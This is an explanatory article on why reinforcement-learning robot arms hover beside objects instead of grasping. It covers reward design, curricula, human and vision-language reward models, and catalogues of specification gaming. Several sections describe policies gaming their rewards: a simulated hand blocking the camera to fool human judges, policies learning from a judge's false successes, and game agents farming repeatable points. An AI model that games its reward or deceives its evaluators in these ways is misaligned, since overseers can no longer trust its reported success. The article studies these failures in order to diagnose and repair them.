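Several people have posted on public forums about robot arms that hover instead of grasping. None of them reports scoring a scripted grasp with the training reward, and the causes that other users suggested remain guesses.

One user replaced the Franka in Isaac Lab's lift task with a UR5 arm and a Robotiq gripper. After 1,500 epochs (rounds of training), the arm lifted the cube without trouble. When the user swapped the cube for a cylinder, the arm was still hovering over it after 3,000 epochs and had never lifted it. The user had raised the height that counts as lifted, to allow for the taller object, and had added a rule that ended the episode if the cylinder fell over.

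If the reward weights were still the 1 and 15 in the Isaac Lab tutorial, a successful lift would earn far more than hovering, which points to stuck learning or a physical fault. The new rule is also a plausible cause, because ending the episode raises the break-even chance of success from 0.7% to 6.3% if a failed attempt would otherwise lose ten steps of proximity reward. One reply suggested a bonus of 0.2 per step for keeping the cylinder upright, but an arm hovering over a standing cylinder would also collect it, raising the break-even chance to 7.4%. The reply also mentioned the gripper's contact with the curved surface and testing the arm by hand. Training once without the new rule would show whether it matters.

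In *RL Lift env can't train successfully*, the arm only got close to the object. The user had confirmed in Isaac Sim that the gripper could clamp, which makes a broken gripper less likely but doesn't rule out a fault that appears only in the training software. Nvidia's forum staff referred the user to GitHub without diagnosing the problem. Since the standard Franka had learned the task, the quickest check would be to undo the user's changes one at a time, including the removal of a reward term for angular velocity.

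The Kinova arm began to retreat around training round 500. Its owner had tried changing the stiffness and damping of the joints, their speed limits and the accuracy of the physics calculation. Someone replied that the problem was the reward, citing the rising movement penalties and the task's goal, which is to bring the cube to a position above the table, not to grasp it where it lies. The target position can't be the whole explanation, because the standard lift task has one too and other arms learn it.

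Withdrawing gives up proximity reward, so this arm wasn't simply collecting it. The designer could use the reward weights from round 600 to score an episode that hovers, one that withdraws and one that lifts. If withdrawing scores higher than hovering, the penalties are too large. If lifting scores highest, the policy is stuck in a behavior that earns less than lifting would.

In the thread *PPO for rl_games vs skrl*, a user reported that a robot arm learned to grasp with the rl_games library but only to reach with skrl, on the same task. The developer of skrl recommended new settings and reported better rewards with them. Two of the settings, a wide initial spread of random actions and a small bonus for unpredictable actions, encourage varied behaviour. But the developer also changed the learning rate, the amount of data per update and the treatment of time limits, so the comparison doesn't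 show which change helped. The user later reported that, with the same parameters and tasks, the robot grasped with skrl 0.10.2 but not with 1.0.0. The thread ends without an explanation.

Another user controlled a simulated Franka robot arm with V-JEPA 2-AC, a model from Meta that predicts how a robot's actions will change what a camera sees. A planner tries out sequences of actions in the model and picks the one whose predicted outcome is closest to a goal image. The gripper moved towards a cube and consistently stopped a few centimetres above it. The result was similar whether the goal image showed the cube in a new place or the gripper holding it. Planning four steps ahead instead of two didn't help, nor did considering 256 sequences instead of 64.

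This setup had no shaping reward, so hovering alone doesn't prove that a robot has one. But the planner does minimise a kind of distance, and the model may represent a gripper just above a cube much like a gripper around it. The user also suspected an unfamiliar camera angle or a mismatch between the model's action format and the simulator's. A version of the replay test would narrow this down by comparing the goal image with one picture of the gripper hovering and one of it holding the cube. If the holding picture is closer to the goal, the score is probably sound and the planner or the controls are at fault.

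### Matching the repair to the cause

| What the tests find | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Hovering scores more than a scripted grasp | The reward |
| The scripted grasp fails | The gripper, contact physics or controls |
| The grasp works and scores more, but the policy never closes its fingers | Exploration, starting positions, demonstrations |
| The policy closes its fingers in the wrong place | What the policy observes |

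The designer should check for physical faults first, because no learning method can overcome a gripper that can't hold anything. In *Isaac Sim gripper going through object*, a simulated gripper closes around a cylinder and then passes through it. Another user in that thread found that reducing the finger force helped somewhat, but adding friction didn't. *Robotiq 2F-140 Gripper* reports that too much force pushes the object through the fingers during the lift, and too little lets it fall. The arm in *Robot Arm Cannot Pick Up Heavy Objects in Isaac Sim* lifts objects under 10 grams and drops heavier ones. With grippers like these, hovering may be the best policy the simulator allows. The designer should adjust the fingers' collision shapes, force and friction until the scripted grasp works nearly every time before training again.

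Faulty observations can make a sound policy miss. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) moved a pick-and-place policy from a simulator to a real arm, where it succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. It had trained on exact positions and failed when the camera's estimate of the box's position was slightly off. After they retrained it with random errors of about 1 cm, it succeeded in all 5. Breyer and colleagues attributed some of their real-world failures to the fingers closing too early because the depth camera's images were noisy around the gripper.

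### More exploration and easier practice

Breyer and colleagues used no proximity reward, but they also produced an arm that lined up with objects and often failed to close its gripper. They first trained a policy on a simplified task, in which software lowered the gripper steadily and closed it at a set height. They then trained a second policy to imitate the first with full control of the arm and fingers. The second policy picked up single objects in 54% of simulated trials. Further reinforcement learning with more random variation in its actions quickly fixed the problem and raised the success rate to 90%.

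Learning can fail even when waiting is heavily penalized, as it did in three of five training runs with their shaped reward. The reward gave points for detecting a grasp and raising the object, but subtracted the most points these could add in one step. If the formula uses metres, an arm without a grasp lost 11 points per step, so hovering was about the worst thing it could do.

A curriculum, a series of tasks that get harder as the robot improves, made learning much more reliable. At first, objects lay within a 2 cm square, the gripper started 4 cm above the table and a lift of 1 cm counted as success. Each time the success rate reached 70% over the last 1,000 episodes, the task became harder, up to a 20 cm square, a 16 cm starting height and a 10 cm lift. These are the success rates in simulation for the best policy of each kind:

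| Training method | Single object | Pile of five |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped reward, full task from the start | 74% | 80% |
| Shaped reward with curriculum | 94% | 98% |
| Sparse reward with curriculum | 96% | 91% |
| Imitation only | 54% | 56% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 90% | 98% |

The low initial lift mattered most for the sparse reward. Every run with that reward failed when the target was 10 cm from the beginning of training. A curriculum therefore partly replaces a shaping reward, without rewarding the arm for waiting. Starting some episodes with the object already in the gripper, as Popov and colleagues did, has a similar effect.

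### Learning from the wrong outcome

Hindsight experience replay, developed by Andrychowicz and colleagues, lets a robot learn from failed attempts. Suppose an arm is meant to move a box to point A but pushes it to point B. The software stores the episode twice, once as a failure to reach A and once as if B had been the target. The second copy contains a success, even though the reward is sparse. The method needs a policy that takes the target as an input and an algorithm that can learn from old episodes.

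"Hindsight Experience Replay" tested goal relabelling on a simulated arm that had to push a box, slide a puck and pick up a box. The same learning algorithm solved none of these tasks without relabelling, but solved all of them almost perfectly with it.

If a hovering arm never touches the box, the box ends where it began, and the policy learns from the relabelled episode only that an untouched box stays put. For the pick-and-place task, Andrychowicz and colleagues started half the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found this unnecessary if some targets were on the table, where pushing the box is enough.

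Andrychowicz and colleagues also replaced the sparse reward with several rewards based on the box's distance from its target, including a progress reward. None led to success on any task, with or without relabelling, and adding a term that drew the gripper towards the object didn't help. In some experiments, the arm learned not to touch the box. They suggest that the reward penalised the arm for moving the box the wrong way, which an unskilled arm does often. So even a progress reward can teach an arm to avoid the object.

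### Rewards that push attempts apart

Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, attack this kind of stuck learning directly. Their method, Sibling Rivalry, runs the policy twice from the same start with the same goal. A run that reaches the goal gets 1. Otherwise its reward is

min(0, −(distance to the goal) + (distance to where the other run ended))

Suppose a cube starts 20 cm from its target. In one run the arm leaves the cube alone, and in a second run it knocks the cube 5 cm in the wrong direction. A plain distance reward gives these runs −0.20 and −0.25, so the arm learns to leave the cube alone. Sibling Rivalry adds the distance between the cube's final positions in the two runs, so the second run scores −0.25 + 0.05 = −0.20, the same as if the arm had left the cube alone in both runs. If the arm had knocked the cube 5 cm sideways instead, the second run would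 have scored about −0.16, which is better than leaving the cube alone in both.

The method also usually ignores the run that ended closer to the goal, unless that run succeeded or the two runs ended near each other. The closer run is more likely to have ended at a local optimum, and learning from it would pull the policy further toward that optimum. As the policy gets better at reaching the goal, the reward becomes the original sparse reward.

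In a maze where the direct route led to a dead end, a standard algorithm with a plain distance reward never reached the goal in five training runs. With Sibling Rivalry it reached the goal in all five, while hindsight relabelling succeeded in one. Two other experiments are more like grasping. In one, an agent had to copy a picture by switching pixels on a grid, and because random switching mostly made the picture worse, it quickly learned never to switch any. In the other, an agent in the building game Minecraft stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. Sibling Rivalry prevented both failures.

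Trott and colleagues did not test grasping, and their method would probably need changes to work for it. The distance would have to be measured from the object to its target, because an arm could keep the distance between gripper and object small by hovering. If neither run moves the object, both end with it in the same place, and the method cannot push the two outcomes apart. The method also needs a threshold for deciding when two runs ended close together, and in the hardest mazes only a carefully chosen value worked well.

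*Into My Arms* (2026), a paper on training humanoid robots to carry objects and people, also treats rewarding distance to a final position as a source of local optima. It gives the object a path of waypoints and rewards the robot for moving it along them. This could help a robot that is holding an object and pushing it against an obstacle, but an arm that has never managed a grasp would still need practice with the first few centimetres.

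### Whether a stuck arm is gaming its reward

*Specification gaming examples in AI* excludes merely suboptimal solutions, so by its standard an arm that earns 338 when 6,338 is available isn't gaming its reward.

It makes more sense to compare the unwanted behaviour with the intended one, as Knox and colleagues do when they look for loopholes, than to test only whether the policy is suboptimal. Hovering is specification gaming if it earns more reward than a proper grasp, as it does with the one-off bonus of 100, and stuck learning if it doesn't. Suboptimality alone can't settle the question because hardly any learned policy is optimal. An arm might exploit a genuine loophole badly, for example by hovering at 3 cm when 1 cm would earn more.

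One could object that a proper grasp is the wrong comparison, since the arm can't perform one yet. If it succeeds in 1% of its attempts and each failure loses the cube, it earns more reward by hovering than by trying. The arms that learned not to touch the box were also responding sensibly to the penalties they received. On this view, the specification is flawed because the reward encouraged the wrong behaviour in an arm that couldn't yet grasp reliably.

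It is a flaw in the reward design, but if we called it gaming, the same reward would count as gamed early in training and not later, simply because the arm had improved. Knox and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a car learns not to move because the crash penalty is too large for a beginner. They argue that the true reward shouldn't depend on the current policy's skill, and suggest starting with a better policy or using a crash penalty that begins small and grows to its true value.

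Knox and colleagues also dislike the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" because they imply that an agent is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed objective. A stuck arm hasn't optimised its objective correctly, so the label fits it even less well. A hovering arm belongs on a list of specification gaming examples only if someone has checked that grasping would have scored lower.

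## Letting people or models judge the grasp

Every reward discussed so far is a formula. Its designer had to decide in advance how to recognise a grasp from distances, heights and contact forces, and an arm can satisfy such a test by flipping a brick rather than lifting it. Some designers instead have a person or a trained model judge the robot's behaviour, and turn the judgments into a reward.

The main attraction is that people can often recognise a good outcome more easily than they can define it, as Krakovna and colleagues point out. Researchers at OpenAI spent two hours writing a reward for a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, but the robot learned a more elegant one from a person who answered about 900 questions in less than an hour. A judge can also work from camera images, and almost any robot can have a camera. A formula needs measurements such as the cube's exact position,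 which a simulator provides but a real workbench usually doesn't.

### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano and colleagues trained the policy and the reward model at the same time. While the policy acted in a simulator, a person compared pairs of one- to two-second clips and either picked the better one, called it a tie or answered "can't tell". The reward model, a neural network, gave each moment of a clip a number, and training adjusted the network so that these numbers predicted the person's choices. The policy learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the numbers as its reward.

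The numbers predict choices through the formula

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

where R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards for the two clips. Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. If clip A has a total of 3 and clip B a total of 2, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. If people keep choosing B, training lowers the numbers for A and raises those for B. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that any answer was random, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs.

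The method needs little human time. People took three to five seconds to judge an average pair. On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 answers nearly matched training on the true reward. Each experiment with real people took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time.

However, people have to keep giving answers throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues used only answers from the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies never ended. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains that this happens because the agent keeps reaching situations that nobody has judged, and the reward model has to estimate their value. If an estimate is too high, the agent learns to seek out that situation.

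Human judges can also bring the proximity reward back. Early in training no clip contains a grasp, so a person trying to help would choose the clip with the gripper nearer the cube. In the racing game Enduro, people similarly favoured any progress towards passing another car, and the resulting agent beat one that the same algorithm had trained on the game's score. In a grasping task, the reward model would first learn to reward closeness, and later comparisons would have to teach it that holding the cube is worth much more.

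### The hand in front of the camera

In the best-known failure of this method, a simulated robot hand moved between the object and the only camera, so that people watching thought it was grasping. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene so that people could estimate depth, and OpenAI reported that this solved the problem.

The original account of this case is a few sentences and an animation in OpenAI's blog post. Catalogues, such as the one by Krakovna and colleagues, usually credit it to the 2017 research paper, but that paper's eight robot tasks involve balancing, moving about and reaching for a point, not grasping. Neither the paper nor Leike and colleagues' post on the same project mentions the hand or the white lines. OpenAI did not report how many comparisons people made or how often the hand grasped the object once the lines were there, so the case shows that this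 failure can happen but not how common it is.

An invented example shows how the failure could arise. Suppose people prefer a hand in front of the object to a hand visibly beside it 90% of the time, but can't tell the hand in front from a real grasp, so they choose each half the time. Under the formula for preferences, the fitted total reward for the hand in front is then about 2.2 higher than for the hand beside the object, and equal to the total for a grasp. The policy can hide the object without controlling the fingers, so it would probably learn to do that first and then have nothing to gain from grasping. More comparisons from the same camera wouldn't help, because people still couldn't tell the hand in front from a grasp.

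A careful person might answer "can't tell" instead. But Christiano and colleagues left those comparisons out of the training data, so that answer wouldn't lower the reward for blocking the view. The reward model would have to estimate that reward from similar-looking clips, which might well include real grasps.

### Models that judge from images

Many recent systems replace the human judge with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and can answer questions about a video. The designer types in the task, and the model returns a verdict or a score. People no longer have to compare thousands of clips, but the model's mistakes become part of the reward.

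*SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) limits the damage by using images only to grade failures. Attempts that the training environment reports as successful earn 1. A failed attempt earns between 0 and 1, depending on how closely its video resembles the successful ones. A near-grasp can therefore earn partial credit, but never as much as a grasp. On a standard set of simulated tasks, this training raised the success rate from 48.9% to 99.2%.

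Without a true success signal, the image model also has to judge whether the robot succeeded. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) tried this in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* on Assemble-Nut, a task in which a simulated arm picks up a nut and fits it onto a peg. The only reward was a vision-language model's yes-or-no verdict. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose, but the arm never completed the task. The model often gave a "yes" too early, for example while the arm was still picking up the nut, and the policy learned to earn reward from these false successes.

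Their remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the model as it is and rewrites its instruction. In simulation it starts from three demonstrations and cuts each one off at every step, which produces many clips of unfinished attempts and some of finished ones. A second model looks at clips that the judge got wrong and proposes a new wording. The software keeps the wording if it improves this score, and repeats the process 100 times:

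(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted)

The small weight makes false successes matter far more than missed ones. It also means the search can get stuck on an instruction that makes the model reject everything, because that instruction scores 1 out of a possible 1.01. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore ran the search ten times and kept the best result.

In a task where the arm moves a can, the new instruction cut the rate of false successes on the demonstration clips from 26.1% to zero, but it also cut the share of finished clips that the model accepted from 100% to 68.8%. This tradeoff is worthwhile if the misses are fairly random. A policy that always succeeds would then earn 0.69 per episode on average, which is more than it would earn by failing, as long as the model keeps rejecting failures. But if the policy found a kind of failure that the model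 always accepts, it would earn 1 per episode, more than it could earn by succeeding.

The policies' success rates in simulation also rose by up to 40%, and a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot did about as well as it did with a hand-written success test. But some of the new instructions are odd. One describes a blue stick as red, apparently because it looks that way to the model, so a person can't easily check them by reading them.

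For a grasping task, the method should help against ordinary hovering. In every demonstration of a grasp, the gripper is briefly beside the object but not yet holding it, so a clip that stops there shows a near-grasp. But a competent demonstrator never holds the gripper in front of the camera, so the search would have no clip of that position to learn from, and a policy could still discover it.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, wrote rules against this, although their judge scores computer-generated videos of robots, not a robot's policy. They had found that generated videos could score well when blur or other objects hid their defects, or when they showed little movement. Their judge describes the video before it receives the task, then checks the description against a list of requirements. Merely approaching an object doesn't count as success,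 and a video scores zero if something essential is hidden. Under such a rule, a robot hand would gain nothing by blocking the camera. A real grasp that happened to be out of sight would also earn nothing, so the designer would have to place the camera carefully.

### More successes and more wrong drawers

The failure on Assemble-Nut is easy to notice because the arm never succeeds. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a failure that rising success can conceal. The robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm, and the upper drawer starts partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulls the upper drawer out by more than another 20 mm and fails to open the middle one.

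The reward came from Robometer, a model that takes eight video frames and the instruction and returns a probability of success. Training started from a policy that had learned from demonstrations. That policy opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues trained it five times with Robometer and five times with a true completion reward, which measured how far the middle drawer was open. Each run used 5,040 attempts. They tested every policy from the same 512 starting conditions, using the simulator's record of the drawers rather than the reward model. The table also includes a second reward model and the training recipe that Robometer's developers recommend.

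| Reward | Training runs | Success (percentage points) | Wrong-object failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, developers' recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |

Both figures rose in all five Robometer runs. The gap in wrong-object failures between the Robometer and true-completion runs was 9.2 points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 13. Three further runs with each reward gave a similar result. Since the two groups differed only in the reward, the reward must have caused the gap.

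A designer who watched only the success rate would have been satisfied, and testing Robometer beforehand would have been reassuring too. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, it did so only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The overall figure was high because 352 of the 424 failures in the test were of other kinds, mostly attempts that made little progress, and those were easy to recognise.

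Luo and colleagues then tested the policies, without further training, on a real Franka arm with a matching cabinet. They ran 120 trials with the initial policy and 120 with each reward, spread over three training runs.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

On the real robot, the gap in wrong-object failures was 14.2 points, with an interval from about 4 to 25. The effect clearly carried over, but its size is uncertain.

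### When a near-grasp becomes more common

It may seem that a reward model is safe as long as successes get the highest scores. Luo and colleagues show why that isn't enough. Fine-tuning usually includes a penalty for moving far from the initial policy. The best compromise between reward and penalty multiplies the probability of each possible attempt by

e^(r/β)

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here r is the attempt's reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average over all the attempts it competes with. It doesn't have to score higher than success. In the drawer task, Robometer gave successes 0.64 on average, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. Both outcomes were well above average, so both grew at the expense of attempts that achieved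 little.

Luo and colleagues studied errors involving wrong objects, but the same arithmetic applies to hovering and any other failure that scores well. In a hypothetical example, a robot arm grasps a cube in 10% of attempts and makes a near-grasp in 15%, with its gripper around or in front of the cube but not holding it. The other 75% are outright failures. A reward model gives grasps 0.80 and outright failures 0.10. The table shows how often each outcome occurs as optimisation gets stronger, for two possible near-grasp scores.

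| Strength of optimisation (1/β) | Grasps / near-grasps, if near-grasps score 0.60 | Grasps / near-grasps, if near-grasps score 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% / 15% | 10% / 15% |
| 2 | 26% / 26% | 22% / 37% |
| 4 | 47% / 32% | 30% / 56% |
| 10 | 83% / 17% | 29% / 71% |
| 50 | 100% / 0% | 5% / 95% |

When near-grasps score 0.60, they become more than twice as common at first, and decline only once grasps are common enough to raise the average reward above 0.60. If a misleading camera angle raises the score for near-grasps to 0.85, grasps also become more common for a while, but near-grasps eventually replace them. (Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidate actions would favour near-grasps for the same reason.) Luo and colleagues saw a similar reversal when training was limited to choosing among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that steer the robot. In one run, successes fell from 12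 to 4 out of 64 attempts, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

The formula only changes how often existing behaviours occur. If the invented arm never grasped to begin with, it would still never grasp, and at a strength of 10, near-grasps scoring 0.60 would make up 96% of its attempts. Real training can also produce new behaviour, so the formula gives a first approximation.

The right comparison also depends on which attempts an outcome can replace. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the red cube, and the relevant comparison was between those two scores. Luo and colleagues predicted before training which of three arrangements would go wrong. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two. Likewise,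 if an arm always reaches the cube and training only changes the side it approaches from, the designer should compare the score of a near-grasp with that of a grasp rather than with the average of all attempts.

This gives designers a check to run before training. They let the initial policy make a few hundred attempts, label the outcomes, score each attempt with the reward model and compare the averages. Luo and colleagues' predictions were right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of them before training. The check would also have worked on video of the real robot, where Robometer gave the initial policy's wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all its attempts.

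### Putting the other objects back

When the check predicts trouble, the reward has to change, since gentler optimisation only slows the problem down. Luo and colleagues do this by altering the images that Robometer scores. After each attempt, the software copies the simulator's state, returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and renders the frames again for Robometer to score. If the robot pulled out the upper drawer, the new frames show it back in its original place, so the attempt appears to have achieved nothing.

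In three drawer runs with this reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as with the true completion reward. On the real arm, wrong-object failures were 10.8%, less than half the rate with ordinary Robometer. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% with no wrong stacks. Re-rendering the frames without moving anything back didn't help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule that gave no reward if any other object moved failed on the drawer task, because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

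The repair wouldn't help with hovering, because a hovering arm leaves every object where it was and the new frames would look the same as the old ones. A comparable repair for grasping might render the scene without the arm. A cube that the arm had only covered would then be visible on the table, while a lifted cube would appear in midair. Luo and colleagues didn't test this, and a reward model might score such unusual images incorrectly.

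### Language models that write the reward

A language model can also write the reward code, so that people don't have to write it by hand. Eureka, a system from 2023, gives OpenAI's GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code. It trains a robot with the resulting reward, reports the results back to GPT-4 and asks for a better version. *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (Turcato, Iovino and colleagues, 2025) reports that Eureka solved simulated tasks that could not be solved with a sparse reward, and that its rewards were more robust than human-written ones.

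The repetition is there because a first draft often contains sensible terms with bad weights. Turcato and colleagues give an example of a reward that a language model might write for pushing an object to a target:

−d + b if the robot is touching the object, and −d otherwise

where d is the object's distance from the target. If the bonus b is large, touching the object earns nearly all the available reward and pushing it adds very little, much as with a proximity reward. They also ran a small test in which the agent received the bonus at every step, wherever it moved. It learned well with b = 1 and much worse with b = 10. They blame the size of the bonus, which makes the differences in distance tiny by comparison.

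Their own system, ARCHIE, makes do with one draft because it fixes the most important weight in advance. GPT-4 writes the shaping terms, and a set formula determines the reward for finishing:

10 × T × max(sum of the bonuses, 1)

T is the maximum number of steps in an episode, which was 1,000 in their experiments, so finishing always earns at least 10,000. Their discount factor was 0.99, so hovering for a bonus of 1 per step is worth at most 100. Even if a failed attempt lost all of that, an arm with a chance of success above 1% would earn more reward on average by trying.

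Turcato and colleagues compared ARCHIE with rewards that GPT-4 wrote freely, on three simple two-dimensional tasks. They generated ten rewards of each kind per task and trained ten agents with each reward. ARCHIE's agents solved the tasks consistently, and the others were much less consistent. On ten simulated robot tasks, ARCHIE's agents reached high success rates in most, while agents trained with a hand-written reward solved only a few. That reward used distance alone, however, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a careful engineer could achieve.

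The fixed formula prevents errors in weighting, but not errors in what a term measures. GPT-4 also writes ARCHIE's test for success, and if that test checks only the height of one point on an object, flipping the object earns the reward of 10,000. The prompt recommends rewarding finger contact for grasping and height for lifting, but an arm can earn these rewards by nudging or tilting the object. Newer language models would probably notice more of these problems, but their prompt would still contain the same advice.

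Gumbsch and colleagues' 2026 method uses the language model only to word an instruction, and tests every draft on labelled clips before any robot trains with it. ARCHIE has no such step, but a similar test for reward code would be easy to add. It would score a few recorded grasps and near-grasps with each draft, and reject any draft that ranks a near-grasp above a grasp.

### What a designer can add

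For a single grasping task in a simulator, a judge is hardly worth using, because the simulator already tracks the cube's height. Judges are more useful on real robots, or when a designer doesn't want to write a success test for each of many tasks. In those cases, extra evidence can make near-grasps easier to detect.

| Addition | What it can expose | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Visual depth cues | A hand in front of the object | Some work on the scene |
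| A second camera at right angles | A hand in front of the object | Another camera and twice the footage to judge |
| Contact sensors in the fingers | Fingers that close on nothing | Extra hardware on a real robot |
| Simulator state | Nearly any failure, if the success test is right | A test for each task, and training only in simulation |
| Labelled near-misses | Failures similar to the labelled ones | People's time |

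A second camera is the obvious fix when the hand blocks the view, but none of these studies measured how much it helps. Gumbsch and colleagues suggest demonstrations from several viewpoints, but their aim is to keep the instruction from depending on one camera's conditions. Two cameras also can't show whether the fingers are gripping firmly. Asking the judge whether the object has left the table is a better test of that, and it needs no extra camera.

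Contact is easy to measure in a simulator, and ARCHIE's rewards use it. On a real arm without sensors, the designer can instead check whether the fingers close completely, which they can't do around a solid cube. Neither measurement proves that the arm can lift the object, so the judge still needs to see a lift.

The best evidence is for training a reward on labelled attempts. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 labelled attempts at the drawer task, 91 of them successful, and used its output as the reward. From a second starting policy, this raised success by 15.8 points, compared with 8.4 for Robometer, and wrong-object failures didn't increase. The labels came from the simulator, but a person spending ten seconds on each video could produce them in about an hour. Labelling all 5,040 attempts in a training run would take 14 hours.

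Some of those 384 attempts came from policies that had already trained against a learned reward, so the classifier had examples of what such training produces. To get the same protection against near-grasps, a designer would have to train a policy, collect the attempts that the judge wrongly accepts, label them and train again.

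## How hovering compares with known cases in games and simulated robots

Researchers used to share stories about unwanted solutions mostly by word of mouth. They closed the loophole, ran the experiment again and left the odd result out of the paper. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) published what they believed was the first collection of such stories. Their field is digital evolution, in which a program makes copies of a design with random changes, scores them and breeds from the best. The score, called a fitness function, serves as the reward and fails in similar ways.

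"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" is a "greatest hits" collection of 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 submitted in response to a call on the field's mailing lists. Not all of them are failures. In one pleasant surprise, a digital organism evolved a step counter that let it stop exactly at the end of a food trail.

Krakovna started a list of specification gaming examples in April 2018. It began with 30 examples from earlier lists, and people submitted about 20 more through a public form. Krakovna checks whether each one is gaming or just surprising. Krakovna and colleagues put the total at around 60 in April 2020, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as "dozens" of cases.

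In August 2026 Dharna and colleagues, including Lehman and Krakovna, published a collection of 26 accounts from across machine learning. Researchers supplied 16 of them first-hand, and the rest come from interviews and publications. Twelve are in the chapter on reward hacking, another name for specification gaming. The collection also includes successes, such as a famous winning move in the board game Go, and mostly leaves out tests staged to see whether a model will misbehave.

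### Faults in the reward and faults in the environment

Dharna and colleagues divide those twelve accounts into two groups of six. In the first group, the reward itself was flawed, and the agent scored well while playing within the rules. In the second, the reward may have been sensible, but the simulator or its surroundings allowed something the designers hadn't planned for. The usual repair is to rewrite the reward in the first group, and to fix a bug or add a rule in the second.

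They call the boundary fuzzy because the reward and the environment define the task together, so a designer can often repair the same fault on either side. Hovering is an example. The obvious repair is to change the reward, but a designer could instead end the episode whenever the gripper spends 50 steps beside the cube without touching it. (The arm might then learn to back away at step 49.)

### Rewards that agents can collect repeatedly

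CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI researchers included it in an internal set of racing games, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players. According to the researchers, no boat could score as much by completing the course normally.

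The points for targets are a shaping reward, and Krakovna and colleagues use the case to show how such a reward can change the best policy. But Dharna and colleagues point out that the reward alone didn't cause the problem. The same points might have led the boat round the course if the targets had been in different places or there had been no lagoon, so a designer who reads only the reward code would miss the effect of the layout.

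Something similar happened in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II in which a separate agent controls each unit. The designers rewarded damage to an enemy's hit points or shield. Units of one race, the Protoss, slowly regain their shields. The agents learned to stop attacking, let the shields recover and then damage them again.

Suppose an enemy has 80 shield points and 80 hit points, and each point of damage earns 1. Killing it immediately earns 160. Letting its shield recover fully twice before killing it earns 320. The agents earn the most by waiting until the battle is almost over to kill the enemy, just as an arm with an undiscounted one-off bonus earns the most by hovering almost to the end before grasping.

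The designers patched this exploit. One possible fix is to copy the lifting reward of Nouri and colleagues, which is given only when a cube exceeds its greatest height so far. The StarCraft agents would then earn points only when the enemy's combined shield and hit points fell to a new low.

NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, is a less clear-cut case. To win, a player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it to the surface. Agents do this so rarely that they learn nothing from a reward for winning alone, so researchers usually train them on the game's score, which counts monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there.

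An agent that won the game would also collect points for its kills and each level it passed, so winning might well have scored more than camping. But a weak agent that goes deeper soon dies and loses the points it could have earned by staying where it was. A clumsy arm that knocks the cube out of reach loses reward in much the same way.

The case that looks most like hovering comes from the video game *Pokémon Red*. Peter Whidden wanted an agent to explore the game's large world, so he rewarded it for seeing new screens. At each step the software compared a shrunken copy of the screen with stored ones and gave a reward if none matched closely enough. The reward got the agent out of its starting room and into the first town, where it stopped beside some animated water and flowers. The animation and passing characters kept producing screens that the software counted as new.

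Whidden fixed this by raising how much a screen had to differ before the software counted it as new. Dharna and colleagues doubt that such fixes will always be so simple. For example, if the software compared the objects on the screen rather than the pixels, the agent would stop earning rewards from the flowers, but it might find some other endless source of novelty.

### Measurements that another behaviour can satisfy

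Some rewards fail without any repetition because the program or person measuring success would accept something other than the intended behavior, as with the flipped brick and the hand in front of the camera. A case similar to the brick comes from Peter Krčah's digital evolution experiment with simulated creatures that were supposed to jump.

Krčah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Some creatures evolved into tall towers that scored well without moving. He then scored each creature by the height reached by the body block that started closest to the ground. Some creatures now appeared to jump almost ten times as high as before. They had large blocks on top of a long thin pole, and they kicked off and fell head first, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air.

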